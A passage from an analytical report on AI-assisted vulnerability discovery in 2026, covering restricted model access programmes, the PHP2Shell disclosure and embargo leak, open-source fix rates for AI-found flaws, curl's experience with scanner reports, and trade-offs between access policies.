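These attacks show that regional software is vulnerable and can be worth attacking, but they all predate restricted access, so they are not evidence of displacement. They also make future cases harder to interpret. Lazarus would probably attack Korean banking software in 2027 whether or not Google had Mythos, because it wants access to South Korean organisations and those organisations use that software. An increase over the number of such attacks in earlier years, or attacks by groups that had not previously targeted Korea, would be evidence of displacement.

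### A test that could settle the matter

A convincing test would first sort products by whether their makers had access when Project Glasswing began, and would keep them in the same groups afterwards. A vendor attacked in May might have applied for access in June, and moving its products into the protected group would make protected products seem to attract attacks. The test should sort products rather than firms, because Microsoft's access does nothing for a version of Windows that no longer gets updates.

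Outsiders cannot do this sorting accurately because Anthropic has not named most of the participants. Anthropic would have to share the list with researchers in confidence, and OpenAI would have to do the same for its own programme. The organisations that joined in June would be especially useful to study. If attackers were avoiding protected products, attacks on this group should have risen in April and May, before it joined, and fallen back some time afterwards.

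The researchers would also need sensors whose coverage did not change. VulnCheck's canaries come closest, because they have supplied data to its catalogue since October 2025, six months before the launch. But VulnCheck adds canaries when new flaws appear, as it did for OpenEMR, and each addition raises the number of attacks it records. A fair comparison would use only products and locations that the canaries covered throughout.

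Canaries also work only for software that attackers can reach over the internet. Tracking attacks on an accounting program on an office computer requires other data, such as antivirus records from a fixed sample of computers. That sample would have to include countries with a lot of domestic software. The seven countries with OpenEMR canaries included Japan and Brazil, but not South Korea or Ukraine.

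The researchers should keep the raw records so that they can search them again whenever someone discloses a new flaw. This would reveal attacks nobody recognised at the time, and it would let the researchers distinguish zero-day from n-day exploitation by the date of the first attack instead of the first report. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş showed that this is feasible by searching old records from 11 million computers. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. For 11 of these, nobody had previously known of any zero-day attack.

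Attackers' own use of AI is the hardest influence to remove. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents that the security company Rapid7 tracked between July and September. This is probably an undercount, because investigators can rarely tell from an intrusion whether a model helped find the flaw. AI use is also spreading among state groups. *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* (Jones, 2026) reports that espionage groups increasingly use Artex and other automated frameworks to speed up their attacks.

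Researchers can't observe which attackers have AI, but they can compare unprotected products that are close substitutes for protected ones with other unprotected products. Displacement should mainly affect the close substitutes, while better AI should help attackers against both groups. The timing should also differ, with displacement following the months when large vendors repaired their code and AI-driven attacks following the release of capable open-weight models.

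| Cause of a rise | Protected products | Unprotected close substitutes | Unrelated unprotected products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Zero-day attacks fall | Zero-day attacks rise | Little change |
| Attackers' better AI | Little change or a rise | Zero-day attacks rise | Zero-day attacks rise |
| Published fixes | N-day attacks rise on copies without the update | N-day attacks rise where code is shared | Little change |
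| Better reporting | No change on fixed sensors | No change on fixed sensors | No change on fixed sensors |

Several of these could happen at once, so the researchers would have to estimate how much each contributed. Releases of open-weight models also overlapped with the repairs in the summer of 2026, which makes timing less useful for separating their effects.

The small number of attacks also makes displacement hard to detect. Glasswing firms have about four zero-days a month. Suppose the programme halved that number and attackers used the other two each month against the "all other firms" in Mosk's table. Those firms normally have about 19 a month, or roughly 115 in half a year. Chance alone would often move that total by 20 in either direction, so the 12 displaced zero-days would be undetectable. Even if researchers knew the normal rate exactly, they would need more than a year and a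 half of data to distinguish the change from chance.

A narrower comparison would reveal a shift much sooner. If the same 12 zero-days all moved to a group of close substitutes that normally has two a month, that group's half-year total would double from 12 to 24, which would rarely happen by chance. The researchers would have to choose the group before looking at the attacks, because among hundreds of possible groups, a few will double by chance in any half-year.

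## Do published fixes endanger systems that are not updated?

A published fix may harm people outside the access programmes, even if attackers do not change targets, by showing attackers how to break into copies of the same software that have not been updated. This harm is easier to observe than displacement, because researchers can compare the dates of attacks on a flaw with the date of its fix. The biggest case so far came in October 2026, when the PHP project fixed two flaws that affected much of the web.

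### What a fix gives away

An attacker looking for a flaw in a large program has to search all of it. Once a fix is out, the attacker can compare the old version with the new one and concentrate on what changed. The release also confirms that a flaw exists, and the severity rating suggests how useful it would be to an attacker. Withholding the details helps only a little, because anyone who can install the update can make the comparison. Companies that run their software only on their own servers, as Cloudflare mostly does, avoid the problem because outsiders never see either version.

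Experts used to need time to turn the comparison into a working attack, which gave owners time to update. AI models now do much of the work. Volker Dusch, a security engineer with the PHP Foundation, says people can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). In the WordPress case in July, the first attacks came about 90 minutes after the fix.

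How long a system stays exposed depends on why it lacks the fix. Reminders to update help only owners who could install the fix today but haven't, and their systems stop being exposed once they install it. The owner of a version past its support date usually has nothing to install and must move to a newer version, which may break the programs that run on it. The problem is harder still when a product contains its own copy of a repaired library, because the owner has to wait for the product's maker to pass on the fix and may not know that the library is there.

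### PHP2Shell

PHP runs on about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found the first of two flaws in PHP that let someone without a password run code on a server. Calif was auditing PHP's source code with funding from OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help. Google's security company Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later, using its own tool together with Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol.

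Patch the Planet offers open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models, but Calif said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. The discovery therefore did not depend on restricted access, and a knowledgeable attacker might have made it too.

The flaws were old. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists every PHP version from 5.4.0, which came out in 2012, as affected. Calif's *php2shell* describes a related flaw that the researcher Stefan Esser found in 2004. Esser didn't publish the exploit because he thought the flaw was too serious, but two commercial firms later developed their own.

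PHP's developers had also known about one of the two flaws since 2024. A developer noticed it while fixing something else, and somebody suggested at the time that an attacker might be able to exploit it. Nobody found a way to, so the developers put other problems first. The security team then considered several fixes, but all had drawbacks. One would have broken existing programs, and another would have forced changes to thousands of extensions. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the PHP Foundation blaming the delay on the team's decision process and lack of resources.

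Calif's working exploit made the repair urgent, but the PHP project could not deliver it to users directly because it publishes source code, which Linux distributors and others turn into the packages that people install. The project therefore shared the fix with vendors in advance under an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) cites a PHP Foundation board member who said that close to 100 vendors took part. Chainguard, a supplier of secured software packages, was one of them.

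The secret came out in pieces:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP. Chainguard finds the flaw itself that night. |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell. |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers appear on forums and social media. |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake. It deletes the video, but copies spread. |
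| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoy servers receive their first suspicious request. |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard releases fixed packages, breaking the embargo. |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP releases its fixes, a day earlier than planned. |

The first public leak was an accident. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the forum user responsible had not known about the embargo. The leak contained no technical details but still caused alarm. The EU's cyber agency, CERT-EU, advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider disconnecting internet-facing applications from public networks. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, reports that many sites went offline before the fixes arrived, and PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that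 governments across Europe took servers offline. Disclosure thus caused hours of lost service, which counts of attacks do not include.

Even with the fix available, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether the update had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

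The ordinary releases left out versions before 8.2, but OffSeq also lists repaired source code for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. Owners of servers on those versions could build a repaired copy or get one from a distributor. OffSeq lists nothing for versions 5.4 to 7.3. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that many servers ran outdated versions. PHP is so common that if one PHP site in ten had no fix available, those sites would be about 7% of all sites whose language is known.

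The October fix was also incomplete. Two days after it came out, the project disclosed a related but less serious flaw. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the project repaired seven critical flaws in November, one of them left over from the PHP2Shell fix. Owners who updated promptly in October therefore stayed partly exposed for another four weeks. Researchers probably found some of these flaws because PHP2Shell had drawn their attention to the surrounding code, though better AI could also explain the discoveries.

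### Did attackers have the flaws before the fix?

The attempt on 17 October puts in doubt the report in CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* that researchers had found the weakness before hackers could exploit it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said several security companies had confirmed exploits in the wild by the night of 20 October, and gave this as one reason for releasing the fix early. Nils Adermann, the PHP Foundation board member, replied that they had seen only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws. When the fixes came out, the foundation's security team had not found any attacker using a working exploit.

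These accounts are easier to reconcile if "exploitation" in the early reports means attempts. Whoever made an attempt had some idea of the flaw but may not have managed to exploit it. The traffic after 20 October is also easy to explain, because by then anyone could have seen the leaked CVE numbers or a copy of Calif's video. OffSeq's first suspicious request arrived about two hours after the video.

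The 17 October attempt came before any public leak. Somebody may have found the flaw independently or got information from one of the organisations in the embargo. It could also have been a defender's test, because companies in the group were checking the fixes that day. No public evidence shows which explanation is right. The timing makes a leak or a test slightly more likely, because an independent discoverer would have had no particular reason to start five days before the planned repair. But Amazon could recognise such an attempt only if it knew what to look for, so it may have missed earlier ones.

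Attackers did compromise some servers later. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported in late October that China-linked hackers had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. Firewalls illustrate the problem of copied code, because their owners usually cannot replace the software inside and have to wait for the manufacturer to update it.

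PHP2Shell only partly supports the idea that fixes endanger outdated systems. Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches, which fits that idea. Yet SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* suggests that few of these attempts led to large-scale break-ins, and OffSeq's decoys recorded only nine source addresses in 48 hours. The earliest attempts certainly did not come from the public release, and nobody can say how many of the later attacks came from reading the fix, because the fix, the video and the news coverage appeared within a day of each other.

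### Attack rates after disclosure

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, studied attacks using honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks. On average, flaws with a published fix drew more attacks than flaws that were still secret or were public without a fix. Releasing a fix for a secret flaw set off a spike in attacks, which then faded, while releasing one for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, although they gradually rose again.

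Most flaws that a vendor finds with a restricted model are unknown to the public until the fix appears, so releasing the fix should cause a spike in attacks. But a spike in attacks on decoys does not by itself show a spike in victims, because decoys also record attacks that would fail on a server with the fix installed.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared releasing vulnerability details to everyone at once (full disclosure) with releasing them to a limited group first. Full disclosure brought the first attacks sooner and spread attacks to more of the possible targets. The total volume of attacks did not change, so attackers were mostly acting earlier. Earlier attacks still matter to late updaters, who might have installed the fix before a later attack arrived.

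They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when many other vulnerabilities were being disclosed, possibly because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders. By that measure, the effect should be larger in 2026, given the flood of new CVE records. Both studies use attacks from the 2000s, though, when fewer programs updated themselves and attackers could not use AI to analyze patches. Mosk's study of Project Glasswing, the best recent evidence, found no clear rise in exploitation after the firms began disclosing more flaws, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large rise in n-day attacks.

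### Organisations that update slowly

The danger from a published fix lasts longer when organisations are slow to install it. *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) followed the server software of more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations from 2000 to 2018, and found that 57% used software with severe known vulnerabilities even though a secure version was available. Some did not update even after news of a severe flaw. The cost of updating mattered more than such news, and organisations responded better to small updates than to those that required a major overhaul.

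The sample leaves out small organisations, such as dental practices. These may install updates more slowly because they have no technical staff, or faster if a hosting company does it all for them.

Recent figures suggest that owners are much slower than attackers. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that, according to Moody's, exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Townsend's article on Rapid7's data for July to September puts the time to exploitation for high-severity flaws at three days. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give a reliable gap, because they come from different samples and time to exploitation covers only flaws that attackers chose to use. Even so, an organisation that takes three months to patch will usually patch too late if attackers take an interest in the flaw.

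*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install fixes quickly. The paper argues that operating this way may have been a reasonable choice, since attackers had little to gain from a small firm and might never have attacked it. AI weakens that reasoning by making attacks cheaper, so that more small firms are worth attacking, and by speeding up exploit development, which leaves those firms less time to respond. Catching up with today's best defenders would not be enough, because the time available keeps shrinking.

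The argument is persuasive for bulk attacks on internet-facing software, but weaker where something other than the exploit limits attackers, such as the work of negotiating ransoms. A small firm can also sometimes avoid the problem cheaply by moving to a hosted service, which may protect it better than trying to patch its own server within three days.

### Can open-source projects still keep a fix secret?

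An embargo is meant to let users install a fix as soon as it is published, by having packages ready that day. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy doubts that this still works for open-source software. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports his argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit before the embargo ends. Open-source projects find it hard to avoid leaving such clues because they do most of their work in public. Madhavapeddy concludes that they need to write and release fixes faster.

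Chainguard's experience with PHP strongly supports this. The company had heard only that something was coming, and by its own account a leading AI model with a basic prompt found the issue in one night. An attacker who had heard the same thing could have tried that too. Lorenc added that Chainguard had been handling hundreds of disclosures a day for three months. Few projects could organise 100 vendors around each disclosure.

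There is a case for embargoes. PHP's held for weeks, and carelessness did more visible damage to it than AI did. The delay also had benefits that immediate publication would not have had: distributors prepared packages, developers repaired some unsupported versions, and companies such as Cloudflare wrote firewall rules that protected sites whose owners had not yet updated. Barnes adds, against Chainguard's decision, that somebody is always probing popular software, so no embargo can survive if reports of probing justify an early release.

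These replies show that an embargo is useful, but not that a long one is safe. Suppose each of 100 organisations has a 0.5% chance of leaking something in any given week. The chance that nothing leaks is then about 61% over one week and 13% over four. The real odds are unknown, but the risk grows with the length of the embargo and the number of people in it. AI makes this worse because a smaller leak is now enough to do harm. A short embargo that includes the main distributors and firewall companies would keep most of the benefit, though small distributors would get less time or none.

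### When a fix reduces harm, and for whom

Leaving a flaw unfixed does not guarantee safety, because attackers may find it anyway. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman of OpenAI argues that AI is making long-standing weaknesses easier for attackers to find. Whether a fix reduces total harm depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw without it.

Suppose 1,000 servers run a program with a secret flaw. If attackers discover it, they break into half of the servers before anyone can respond. If the vendor publishes a fix instead, owners install it on 800 servers in time. Attackers then break into 60 of the other 200, or 30%, which is a smaller share than in the first case because firewall rules stop some attacks.

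| Chance that attackers find the flaw anyway | Expected victims, no fix | Victims, with fix | Risk to a server that never updates, no fix | Risk to the same server, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 60 | 2.5% | 30% |
| 30% | 150 | 60 | 15% | 30% |
| 80% | 400 | 60 | 40% | 30% |

Publishing the fix reduces total harm if attackers have more than a 12% chance of finding the flaw themselves. It reduces harm to a server that never updates only if that chance is above 60%. Between 12% and 60%, publishing the fix reduces total harm but increases harm to those who do not install it.

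AI makes independent discovery more likely, which strengthens the case for publishing a fix, but it also gives owners less time to update before attacks begin. If only 600 of them updated in time, there would be 120 victims, and the fix would reduce total harm only if the chance of independent discovery were above 24%.

For PHP, the chance of discovery in 2026 was probably high. Wiz found the flaws within weeks of Calif, and Chainguard needed only a hint to find them. There had been no known attack using the flaws since 2012, so the chance in any one year used to be much lower, but that record is weak evidence about attackers with current models. An obscure plugin is harder to judge. Fewer people search it, so a flaw might stay hidden longer, but its users are also less likely to hear about a fix.

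All 1,000 owners in the example share the risk if there is no fix, but a fix leaves nearly all of the remaining risk with the 200 who have not updated. That risk also falls on people whose data those servers hold, such as patients and customers, who had no say in the matter. Vendors can reduce it without withholding the fix by providing firewall rules and repairs for old versions. If these halved the risk to servers that had not updated, there would be 30 victims, and each server that had not updated would be better off with the fix once attackers had more than a 30% chance of finding the flaw.

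## Can small and unmaintained projects turn findings into fixes?

Firewall rules and automatic updates help only after someone has written a fix. Large vendors pay engineers to do that. In open-source projects, volunteers do much of this work, and in an abandoned project nobody does it.

Anthropic reported in May that companies had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a tool that searches a customer's own code with a publicly available model. Anthropic had also told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws found by the stronger Mythos Preview, and the maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that the companies were fixing their own code, while volunteers had to work through an outsider's reports. The comparison is rough, because the companies' total isn't limited to serious flaws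 and many of the reports to maintainers were only weeks old.

Anthropic also said that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slow cases. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

### From suspected flaw to released fix

Glasswing partners search their own products, while Anthropic searches open-source projects and reports what it finds to their maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's public figures cover only the open-source reports. A low number of fixes in those figures doesn't mean that Microsoft or Cisco has been slow, and Mosk found no sign that the partners had been slow.

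The first six counts below come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November. The last comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, as counted in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 37,966 candidates | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model produced, before anyone checked it |
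| 6,376 reviewed | Candidates that outside security firms have examined |
| 6,009 confirmed | Reviewed findings that those firms judged real, including flaws already known and ones the maintainer is unlikely to fix |
| 5,087 reported | Findings sent to the maintainers of 680 projects, 1,862 after review and 3,225 without it |
| 3,635 acknowledged | Reports that a maintainer has answered |
| 629 patched | Reported flaws for which the project has since released a fix |
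| 217 marked "fixed" | Entries with that status in the ledger |

The share fixed ranges from 0.6% to 12%, depending on which counts are used. VulnCheck divides 217 fixes by 37,966 candidates, but most of those candidates were never reported to maintainers. Dividing 629 fixes by the 5,087 findings that were reported gives 12%, a better measure of what maintainers have done. Even that is probably a little low, because projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to spot the change itself.

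The ledger shows fewer fixes than the dashboard partly because Anthropic initially withholds details. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but it lets anyone check later that Anthropic hasn't altered the record. Anthropic names the project only when the disclosure window closes, usually 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch. A flaw that a project fixed last month may therefore still be listed as "disclosed".

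The totals support this explanation. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks the ledger down into 4,866 findings reported but not marked fixed, 217 marked fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The first two add up to 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total for reported findings. So about 410 flaws that the dashboard counts as patched are probably among the 4,866 that the ledger doesn't mark as fixed.

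But the waiting period can't explain all of them. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard already showed 421 fixes in early September. A 45-day wait from then would have ended in October, yet the November ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions, and some of the 421 may have turned out to be duplicates. The ledger is probably also out of date. In September, Garrity found 82 CVE records in its main list but only 70 in its separate CVE list.

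The total and the trend both depend on the choice of count. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026).

| | Late May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
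| Marked "fixed", in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck calls it damning that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November. By the dashboard's count there were 208.

Fixes still arrive far more slowly than findings. From late May to November, Anthropic's models produced about 15,000 more candidates, the number of reported findings rose by about 3,500, and maintainers released 532 more fixes. Many of the open reports are old. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, so even if all 629 fixes released by November were for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no patch more than five months later. Most of the 1,596 went out without review, at the maintainers' request, and some probably needed no patch because they were duplicates or harmless.

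Duplicate reports have become a problem. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk, but the November dashboard counts 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings repeated others the company had made, and that the company stopped counting the repeats. Maintainers had presumably already spent time on some of them.

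### Flaws that nobody has reported yet

Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers after review. Some of the rest were already known. Others are waiting because Anthropic lacks the capacity to report them, and it also considers how many reports a project already has. Holding reports back reduces the load on maintainers but leaves real flaws open for longer.

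Other people can find those flaws in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 findings that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. In June he had estimated that reporting everything found by then would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first two months. That was an upper estimate because many candidates would fail review, but the list has since grown by almost two thirds.

So far there is little sign that attackers are using the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck has tracked 442 CVE records that credit the company and knows of attacks on two, one of them in Ghost, a program for running websites. But these flaws are all public, and most probably have a fix. An attack on a flaw still waiting to be handled might go unnoticed, or investigators might not connect it with Anthropic's finding.

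Many of the waiting flaws may also be less serious than they look. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated in the September ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says this is because maintainers apply project-specific rules that the model doesn't have. For example, they know whether anyone can reach the faulty code.

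### Forty-five reports for curl

The project with the best public record of handling such reports is curl, whose code billions of devices use to transfer data over the internet. Its maintainers signed up for Anthropic's free scanning service at the end of October. On 5 November they got an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has published the team's verdicts on the 45:

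| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw that it warned about. (VulnCheck's article uses an earlier count, from when 34 of the reports were public. At that point the team had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine.)

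Only 11% of the 45 reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, but 41 described a real problem. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, considers the reports high-quality but says they present bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. The curl team has also raised its threshold for vulnerabilities this year, and now treats the most far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. Some of the 36 reports classed as bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year ago.

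The reports still took a lot of work. Stenberg spread them over several days to ease the load on the team. Many came with a program that reproduced the problem and a suggested patch. A few of the patches were almost right, but more often someone had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. He has said curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

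Yet the same scanner had already found a flaw that curl rated high in severity, only the third since 2021. On 15 September Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that a malicious server might be able to run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. The report included everything needed to reproduce the attack, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. The team then shortened its release cycle by two weeks and shipped the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. Stenberg thinks most attempts to use the flaw would only have crashed the program, but it probably mattered more to curl's users than all 45 of the November reports.

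Stenberg says that AI reports of invented bugs have almost disappeared from curl since the spring. This differs from the common complaint that AI floods projects with such reports, which Google made when it froze its open-source bounty. The remaining reports are harder to deal with because they are probably right, so the team can't discard them. By November 2026, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

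### What overload does to security

In July the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, except from customers who paid for support. The maintainers used the time to rest and catch up on other work. When the pause ended, Stenberg knew of no harm from it, but he said it was too early to be sure. He had thought companies worried about the gap might buy a support contract, but none did.

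A later change has a clearer drawback. Since 26 October, anyone who finds a low- or medium-severity flaw in curl has had to report it publicly, while reports of more serious flaws stay private. The team hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports and fix the flaws. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit each flaw before the release that fixes it, and he sees no way to avoid that.

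This resembles the harm from published fixes, except that the flaw becomes public before a fix is available. It happened because a few people had more reports than they could handle privately, and it did not require attackers to lose interest in browsers first.

Curl is in a better position than most open-source software. Stenberg works on it full-time, several experienced maintainers share the load, and some of them earn money from support. A library with one volunteer could get the same email. If each report took three hours to read, test and resolve, a volunteer with five hours a week would need 27 weeks to get through 45 of them.

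### Projects that kept up

Mozilla, which has paid engineers, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox is open source, so open-source licensing evidently isn't what slows other projects down.

The CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard also lean towards active projects. Of the 95 listed individually in November, 37 belong to three projects: the encryption library wolfSSL, the office suite LibreOffice and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP. One of the wolfSSL flaws would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine. Less famous software benefited too, including DHIS2, which health ministries in many poorer countries use to manage their data.

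Those records don't show what share of its reports each project fixed, because Anthropic doesn't name projects whose disclosure windows are still open. A project that has ignored ten reports might be missing from them.

Checking findings carefully before sending them may lead to more fixes. Cornelißen also runs a small AI-assisted search called KIberschutz, which has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects. By its own count, the projects have fixed 80% of them. He credits the checks his team makes before a maintainer sees anything. KIberschutz sent an average of eight reports per project and Anthropic about seven and a half, so the average load can't explain the difference between 80% and 12%.

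But other explanations are possible. With only fifteen projects, they could have been chosen for their responsiveness, and the reports they received may be older or easier to act on. Anthropic also spreads its reports unevenly across projects, which its average doesn't show. Comparing fix rates for its reviewed and unreviewed reports to the same projects would help, but the dashboard gives only one total for fixes.

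### Who may ask for a scan

Anthropic opened its scanning service, OSS Scanner, on 8 October. By then its models had produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and people had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck. The scanner avoids this step by sending the model's reports straight to the maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, observes that this solves Anthropic's problem, but whether it solves the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have.

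The service is free and uses the company's strongest models, so projects that join face almost no barrier to access. Long-tail software, such as a plugin with 50 installations, would have trouble qualifying. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the company looks for established projects that matter to infrastructure or to users' security. It considers how old a project is, how often it changes, how many people use it and how exposed it is to attack.

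Anthropic also says the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is sensible, because unchecked reports would overwhelm a team that is behind, but it also means the service suits the projects that need help least.

Another organisation can do some of the work. *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, built a scanning system for one of its own programs and then decided to offer it to the rest as a managed service. A shared team can use what it learns from sorting one project's findings to sort the next project's, which a lone maintainer can't do. But a project has to belong to the foundation, and someone still has to make the repair.

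### When there is nobody to ask

A maintainer has to enrol a project in OSS Scanner, so an abandoned project can't join. A common way to rescue such a project is to fork it, which means somebody else copies the code and continues developing it under a new name. Anthropic usually doesn't scan forks unless they differ substantially from the original and qualify in their own right. Someone who forks a neglected library may therefore have to wait for a scan until the fork has built up its own users.

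Anthropic can still search an abandoned project as part of its ordinary scans, but it would have nobody to send a confirmed flaw to. Its policy is to share details 90 days after reporting a flaw or once a patch is out, whichever comes first. It can extend the deadline by 14 days if the maintainer is making progress, and further in unusual cases. Garrity noticed in June that ten findings were still secret after more than 90 days.

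Neither choice is good for the software's users. If Anthropic publishes the flaw, users learn that they should stop using the program, but attackers learn how to break in. If Anthropic keeps quiet, users go on trusting a program with a flaw that someone else may find. Anthropic could instead announce that the program has a serious flaw and no maintainer, without giving details. But a hint like that may be enough for a capable model to find the flaw, as it was for Chainguard with PHP2Shell.

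Even a clear warning may not get people to stop using an abandoned program. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues found that organisations handled small updates better than major overhauls, and replacing a program usually requires an overhaul.

### A gap without any displacement

Slow repair can leave some software much less safe than the rest even if attackers treat every product alike. Suppose three products each contain a flaw that attackers have a 2% chance of finding in any given month, and nobody is yet defending the products with AI. Then the makers of all three get the same model on the same day, and it finds all three flaws. The first maker fixes its flaw in a month, the second takes a year, and the third product has no maintainer to fix its flaw.

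| | Chance that attackers find the flaw before a fix |
|---|---|
| Fixed after one month | 2% |
| Fixed after a year | 22% |
| Never fixed, still in use after five years | 70% |

An exposure gap has opened even though everyone had equal access and no attacker changed targets. The third product's users are no worse off than before, but they would become worse off if the finding leaked or Anthropic published it without a fix.

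Delay adds more risk as attackers improve. If better models raised attackers' monthly chance of success from 2% to 5%, the product that takes a year to fix would face a 46% risk instead of 22%, while the one fixed in a month would face 5% instead of 2%. The difference between the two would grow from about 20 percentage points to 41.

The example depends on defenders finding the flaws that attackers would want. That is doubtful for curl, since most of the 45 reports described situations that are unlikely to arise in practice. A maintainer may lose very little by leaving those reports open. The danger is that a flaw like the one from September could be reported among them and stay unfixed while the maintainer works through the others.

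## Would wider access reduce the risk to unprotected software?

Wider access to a better model can help small vendors repair their products before attackers find the flaws. It mostly helps attackers when a program has been abandoned, because nobody is there to repair it. The best access policy therefore depends on which unprotected software it is meant to protect.

AI companies often combine the policies below, and Anthropic now runs some version of all four.

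| Policy | Attackers | Long-tail vendors | Unmaintained projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short restricted period, then release | Must wait for the release or for an equivalent open-weight model | Get nothing until the release | Gain time but no fixes |
| Broader verified access | Must get past vetting or steal an account | Can search their own code if they apply | Little change unless vetting fails |
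| General release with safeguards | Get the model but must get round its refusals | Get it at once, though safeguards block some of their work | May face better-equipped attackers sooner |
| Restricted model used on others' behalf | Get no access | Get reports if someone chooses their product | Get reports that nobody acts on, unless someone adopts the project |

### The case for holding a model back

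Anthropic defends restriction as a way to give the makers of the most important software time to repair it before attackers have the same tool. In June, it argued that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong and precise enough to stop attackers while letting defenders work. It also argued that other companies would soon have similar models and might release them without such safeguards. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need access, so it intended the restriction to be temporary.

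The argument for restricting access also applies to unmaintained software. Glasswing doesn't provide fixes to users of an abandoned program, but while attackers lack access to the model, they can't use it to attack that program.

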